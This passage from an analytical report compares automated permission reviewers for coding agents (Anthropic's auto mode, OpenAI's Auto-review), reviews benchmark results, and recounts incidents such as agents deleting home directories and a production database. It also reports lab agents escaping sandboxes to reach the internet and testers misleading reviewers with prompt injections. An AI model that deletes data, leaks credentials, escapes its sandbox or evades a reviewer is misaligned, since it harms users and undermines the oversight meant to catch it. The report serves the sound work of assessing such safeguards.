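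This tests auto mode's design but not Anthropic's model, because the team used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in both cases. The agent was a third company's model. The team was also testing its own invention on tasks that suit it. On 682 tasks from another set, where the harm was not always hidden inside a tool, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Another comparison suggests that the reviewer needs better information more than stricter instructions. When a version of Caper's reviewer read the whole conversation but had no report of the command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. The trial run that produces the report added about half a second per approved command. Caper can't undo effects outside the machine, such as a change to a remote database, so it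 keeps the network closed during the trial run.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, asked what a security system would allow if the agent tried it. For each AgentDojo task, they generated actions that the task did not need and gave more weight to the more harmful ones. In a task to update the user's rent payment, for example, one unneeded action redirects the user's Spotify payment to an attacker. The table compares auto mode with four research systems, all using the same Anthropic model to make decisions.

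| System | Unneeded actions allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate actions refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0.0 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | −11.3 points |

Auto mode refused the fewest legitimate actions of the systems compared and lowered task completion only from 92.4% to 89.0%. It also left the agent free to do much more than its task required. Anthropic partly intended this, since the reviewer looks for dangerous actions, and an unneeded one, such as checking a bank balance, may be harmless. But auto mode would also have allowed every step of 74 of the 581 attacks it faced (13%), compared with 3% to 8% for the other systems. Those attacks would succeed only if they also tricked the agent.

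Progent's result suggests that a system can be stricter than auto mode without losing tasks, though AutoDojo found that Progent reduced performance by up to 7 points. These are office tasks, and the researchers showed auto mode each action without the steps that would normally precede it. Sharma also helped create AC4A, which lost the most tasks.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI uses the reviewer in Codex more narrowly, only for requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 such requests and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240. OpenAI puts the general reduction at a factor of roughly 200.

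OpenAI tested for false blocks by running its automated reviewer on requests that its employees had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them, so its false-block rate was 0.9% if the employees were always right. That is about twice Anthropic's 0.4%, but the comparison is rough because Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Some of the 0.9% may also have been correct refusals, since employees who approve by habit can approve unsafe requests.

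OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of real cases, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because synthetic cases may be easier to catch. Anthropic's reviewer missed far fewer synthetic data leaks than real cases of overreach, although those are also different dangers. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attempts to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

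Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have measured how often Auto-review blocks safe actions or misses harmful ones in ordinary coding work. Wu, Chen and colleagues left it out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the project folder, where Auto-review would never check it. But OpenAI has published the code, so outsiders can study how Auto-review works more easily than how auto mode does.

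OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the automated reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. Auto-review also isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has published only one comparison of auto mode and manual approval in real use, the study of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions. Anthropic says auto mode also did better at every other severity level it tested.

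These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what Anthropic's safety systems flag. Suppose serious harm occurred in 63 of 100,000 manual sessions and 63 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if the systems also flag dangerous actions that the reviewer blocked. The bias could also run the other way, and Anthropic hasn't published the session counts needed to check.

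A model graded each session twice, once for the severity of the harm and once for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grades, or whether the grading model could identify which mode a session had used. The second grade is more worrying because it requires the same judgement the reviewer most often gets wrong. If the reviewer allows a force push because it misreads "clean up the PR" as consent, the grading model may misread it too, and the harm would not count against auto mode.

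The users probably differed as well. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people using it had chosen it or worked for a company that had. They may have been more experienced, or may have followed Anthropic's advice to keep production work in Manual mode. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, leaving more chances for something to go wrong, which makes the lower figure more impressive.

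The result is reasonable evidence that auto mode did not cause a surge of serious harm among the people who chose it, but weak evidence that switching a given person from manual approval to auto mode would cut their risk by more than half. Anthropic could test this better by taking people who had never chosen a mode and comparing their risk just before and just after it later made auto mode their default.

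### Careful users and typical users

Auto mode can replace a careful person's judgement with that of a fallible model. Anthropic acknowledged this when it introduced the reviewer, writing that for someone who approves every action carefully it is "arguably a regression". But Anthropic argues that few people are that careful, and that the reviewer should be compared with a typical user, such as the paid testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when the reviewer caught 89%.

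The reply is convincing as a claim about averages, at least for clearly dangerous commands. The reviewer would miss more of these than the testers did only if it were far worse than Anthropic's tests suggest. The reviewer caught 83% of overreach cases. Even the volunteers with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught only 75.8%, though they judged different requests.

When the danger depends on what the user meant, a human approver has an advantage that none of the experiments measured. A developer who says "cancel my job" knows which job is theirs, but the automated reviewer has to infer this from a few messages, and in Ji and colleagues' tests it usually failed. A developer who reads the approval prompt would probably do much better on those tasks, while one who approves without reading would do no better than bypass mode.

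Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The simplest way to do this is to switch to Manual mode before those changes, but the user has to know when they are coming. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will not warn the user that its changes are high-stakes.

### From option to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for companies on Claude's Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might allow some risky actions when the user's intent was unclear, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The blogger thezvi called auto mode "very obviously The Way, if done properly" in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*.

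On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement doesn't repeat the advice about isolated environments. Anthropic also stopped counting the reviewer's work toward those customers' usage limits, which removed a reason to avoid the mode. Companies on the Enterprise plan and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's own settings files can't turn it on, so downloading someone else's code doesn't either.

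The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode and had been answering permission prompts. People who had set bypass mode as their default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode and arguably a step back for careful people in Manual mode, so the new default does least for the people who would benefit most from auto mode. It may still help indirectly, because new users who see few prompts have less reason to look for a way to turn them all off. Anthropic hasn't said how many people in bypass mode accepted the offer.

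On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It says it used the lessons from Claude Code to improve auto mode in all its products, but that the published data covers only Claude Code. Office work may carry different risks. Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without review because a developer can restore them from Git, but a folder of contracts or spreadsheets usually has no version history. If the apps also let the agent edit files without review, users will need another way to recover what it overwrites.

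## Case reports of restrictions loosened, kept and tightened

Usage records show that many developers turn off permission prompts, but rarely show what happened afterwards. Case reports can link a particular setting to a particular loss, and some explain why a person or company changed the setting. But people choose which cases to publish, and the most detailed accounts often come from companies with something to sell.

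### 290 reports of agents mishandling files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, five university researchers and one at Microsoft collected 290 public reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, public pages where users report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

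The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They read 100 reports to define categories of cause, had an agent label all 290 by cause, and then checked its labels themselves.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action, or followed the wrong instructions | 168 |
| The product's own restrictions failed or didn't suit the work | 218 |
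| The user's review failed | 105 |
| – because actions ran with automatic approval | 80 |
| – because the prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

A report can have several causes. The last two rows add up to more than 105, so at least six reports involved both automatic approval and an uninformative prompt.

Automatic approval here means bypass mode. The researchers write that people turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but they did not count how many of the 80 users gave this reason. The prompts can also be uninformative. In the researchers' own tests, Codex sometimes wrapped a simple edit in several lines of code, and its longest command ran to 330 characters.

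In one report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection had blocked the cleanup, but turning it off also exposed everything else. Forty-one reports involved sandboxes that did not suit the work. The researchers say repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push people to disable it, but they did not count how many people had done so.

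The collection describes causes but can't be used to calculate rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and produced no report. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports. If a quarter of all sessions ran without approval prompts, roughly the share of Claude Code sessions that started that way in June 2026, those sessions were about as likely as others to lead to a report. If only 5% did, they were about seven times as likely.

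People also report some kinds of failure more often than others. They use GitHub issues to complain about a product, so someone who turned off the prompts and then lost a folder may have blamed themselves and reported nothing. Claude Code appears in more reports (97) than any other product, but it may have had more users. The researchers also built an alternative to current restrictions, which gives them a reason to stress the failures it would fix.

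### Three deletions and who approved them

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac while cleaning up packages in an old project. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three are project folders, but `~/` is the user's home directory, which held their documents and stored passwords. Willison (2025) recorded this explanation the next day. Claude had produced it by examining the log after the deletion.

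It is unclear whether the user approved the command. Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for coding agents, discusses bypass mode at length in its account but doesn't say whether this user had turned it on. In tamnd's thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, some commenters assumed bypass mode was on, while others doubted the whole story. If approval prompts were on, the user may have approved the command without noticing its last two characters, or an earlier allow rule for `rm` may have let it through. The case is therefore weak evidence against bypass mode in particular.

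A similar loss happened with permission prompts turned on. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had tried to delete everything on his system, starting from the root directory. It couldn't delete files that his account didn't own, but it deleted all of his. According to Docker, he was not using bypass mode, and Claude Code failed to detect what the command would expand to before he approved it. If that is right, he approved the command without knowing what it would delete, and reading the prompt more carefully might not have helped.

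The third case involved a confirmation request from Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website with Terraform, but he had left Terraform's record of the systems it manages on his old computer. A Terraform command with automatic approval, which skips that request, then deleted the live system behind his online courses, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The loss included two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the database, and the full recovery took about 24 hours.

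Terraform normally lists its planned changes and waits for a person to confirm them. The automatic approval option skips that step but doesn't affect Claude Code's own permission prompts. Its use therefore doesn't show whether Grigorev approved the command in Claude Code, had an allow rule for it, or had turned prompts off.

According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real, and it erased the live system instead of only removing duplicates. A prompt showing only the command might not have prevented this, because someone who expected the command to remove duplicates could easily have approved it. Terraform's list of what it would delete would have given a better warning.

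Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, although he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had earlier advised against running the new site on the same infrastructure as the courses, but he decided that separate setups weren't worth the cost. His account fits automation complacency better than approval fatigue.

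Programmers who discussed the December deletion disagreed about what to do. One called agents unusable outside bypass mode, because approving every action means an interruption every 3 to 15 seconds. Another approves every command and still finds the agent much faster than working by hand. A third had stopped running Claude Code outside a container months earlier, after seeing it work on a file outside its assigned folder.

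### Companies that replaced the prompts

Anthropic says that Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, adopted auto mode to end permission fatigue that was "pushing engineers toward bypassing permissions checks entirely". This is an unusually direct account of oversight eroding within a company. But Anthropic published it in the article announcing auto mode as the default, and does not say how many engineers used bypass mode before or after the change.

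The longer version by Vorwerck, also published by Anthropic, describes two Gusto engineers. One had watched permission fatigue slow his team down, and the other, Chad Kunsman, wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks. These accounts support the claim that permission prompts made bypass mode attractive, but not that the prompts caused many people to use it.

Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a refusal by the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic reported in March, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all of them safe, would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would need to check the refused actions to tell whether the reviewer was right to block them.

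Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, also disliked the prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow. Kai Zhou, one of the engineers, began building a substitute that sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He abandoned it when Anthropic released auto mode. Nuro's engineers still set rules that block the most dangerous commands outright.

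People at all three companies in Vorwerck's article kept some decisions for themselves. Kunsman switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action by hand. Zhou switches out of it when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. At Garner Health, the engineer Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. They chose a few actions where a mistake could be serious or would immediately reach someone else, which should also keep the number of prompts low.

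### Controls that moved or stayed in place

Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, lets agents work with almost complete freedom inside a new project but makes every Git commit himself. He watches changes more closely when fixing bugs or adding small features. He described this in an interview published by IBM, which sells a coding agent called Bob. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion similarly lets Claude run searches freely but requires confirmation for every commit and push.

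This control is less disruptive than a prompt before each command. Goodhart can commit when he is ready, after the agent has finished a piece of work, so the agent doesn't sit idle halfway through.

A commit is only a limited check, though. In a new project, Goodhart commits the agent's first version unedited and then works through it piece by piece, so that commit gives him a version to return to but doesn't show that he has reviewed the code. Controlling commits also doesn't stop an agent from uploading a password or deleting files elsewhere on the machine. In the collection of public reports, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project. Goodhart says he limits the agent's freedom to the project, but IBM doesn't explain what enforces that limit.

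The researchers who collected the reports built YoloFS, which applies a similar idea to the whole file system. The agent's changes stay in a temporary layer until the user accepts them, and the agent sees a list of changed files after each command. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads certain files, such as login keys, because nobody can undo a leak.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them. On 112 simple file tasks, users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, 0.4 with Codex and its sandbox, and 0.9 with ordinary Claude Code. The researchers were testing their own system on very small projects,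 and a user who accepted the final list of changes without reading it would lose much of the protection.

Companies can also take the choice away from individual developers. In Claude Code, administrators can set their organisation's default mode or turn off auto mode entirely. Turning a mode off is the firmer control, because a default only decides how a session starts and users can normally switch modes with a keystroke. Administrators can also add rules that auto mode must never override, even at a user's request. But Anthropic notes that a person can still run an action these rules block by leaving auto mode or typing the command themselves.

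Garner Health used these central settings to loosen restrictions. It made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, replacing lists of approved commands that staff had maintained by hand. The settings still stop a tired developer from changing the company's default in the middle of a task. Neither Anthropic nor Garner Health has reported whether employees get around the settings.

### Laboratories that restricted their own agents

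OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted some of their own agents in the summer of 2026, after agents being tested gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers in any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided one workload at a time what else could resume.

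OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company says the stronger security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how much time was lost.

It does give a figure for one continuing cost. Monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If both come out of a fixed budget, researchers get about 17% less work done. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The work therefore stops if they are unsure, whereas a person who is unsure about a permission prompt can let the agent continue with one click.

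Despite the new restrictions, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the company had agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws but expects to have to "hit pause" again, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

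Anthropic's restrictions also delayed its work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskiest was still awaiting human review. Anthropic paused the training to make time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

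Anthropic tightened some restrictions before it discovered the incidents. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also put security work ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. One result was that its computing clusters now block outgoing network traffic by default.

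Anthropic found that, even with these controls, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, never saw the automated reviewer's verdict. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

Both companies have an interest in appearing careful, and nobody outside them seems to have measured how much research time they lost. Customers will also face some of the delay. OpenAI warns that extra checks on Astra, its newest model at the time, can slow or stop legitimate work. When monitoring pauses a task, Codex users may have to review the action before the agent continues, which is in effect a new permission prompt.

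### Conditions that accompany loosening

In these cases, restrictions were most likely to loosen when the person they delayed could also remove them.

| Case | Who could loosen the restriction | Who bore the delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor user | The user | The user | Turned off delete protection |
| Gusto | Apparently its engineers | Its engineers | Engineers drawn to bypass mode, then auto mode adopted |
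| Nuro | The company | Its engineers | Bypass mode not allowed, and an engineer began building a substitute |
| Goodhart at IBM | Goodhart | Goodhart, but only once the work was done | Kept control of commits |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies | Researchers and the companies | Work paused and restrictions tightened |

Goodhart could drop his rule at any time, but it is little trouble and he values the control it gives him. Nuro's engineers had a reason to want bypass mode but weren't allowed to use it, so one of them looked for a safer way to avoid the prompts. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision to accept a delay was not left to individual researchers.

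These are a few cases that people chose to publish, and their conditions overlap. The two laboratories had central control, but they had also just seen serious failures, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Anthropic's work in April suggests that a company can tighten restrictions before an incident if its managers expect one. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggested that knowing about incidents does not necessarily make individual developers careful.

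Harm from a loosened restriction can also go unnoticed. In the public reports where the researchers could tell when the user found out, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. In 8% of these reports, the user never noticed, typically because an agent had quietly leaked passwords or other credentials. A developer who loosens the network limits and loses a password this way may notice that the prompts have stopped but not that the password has leaked.
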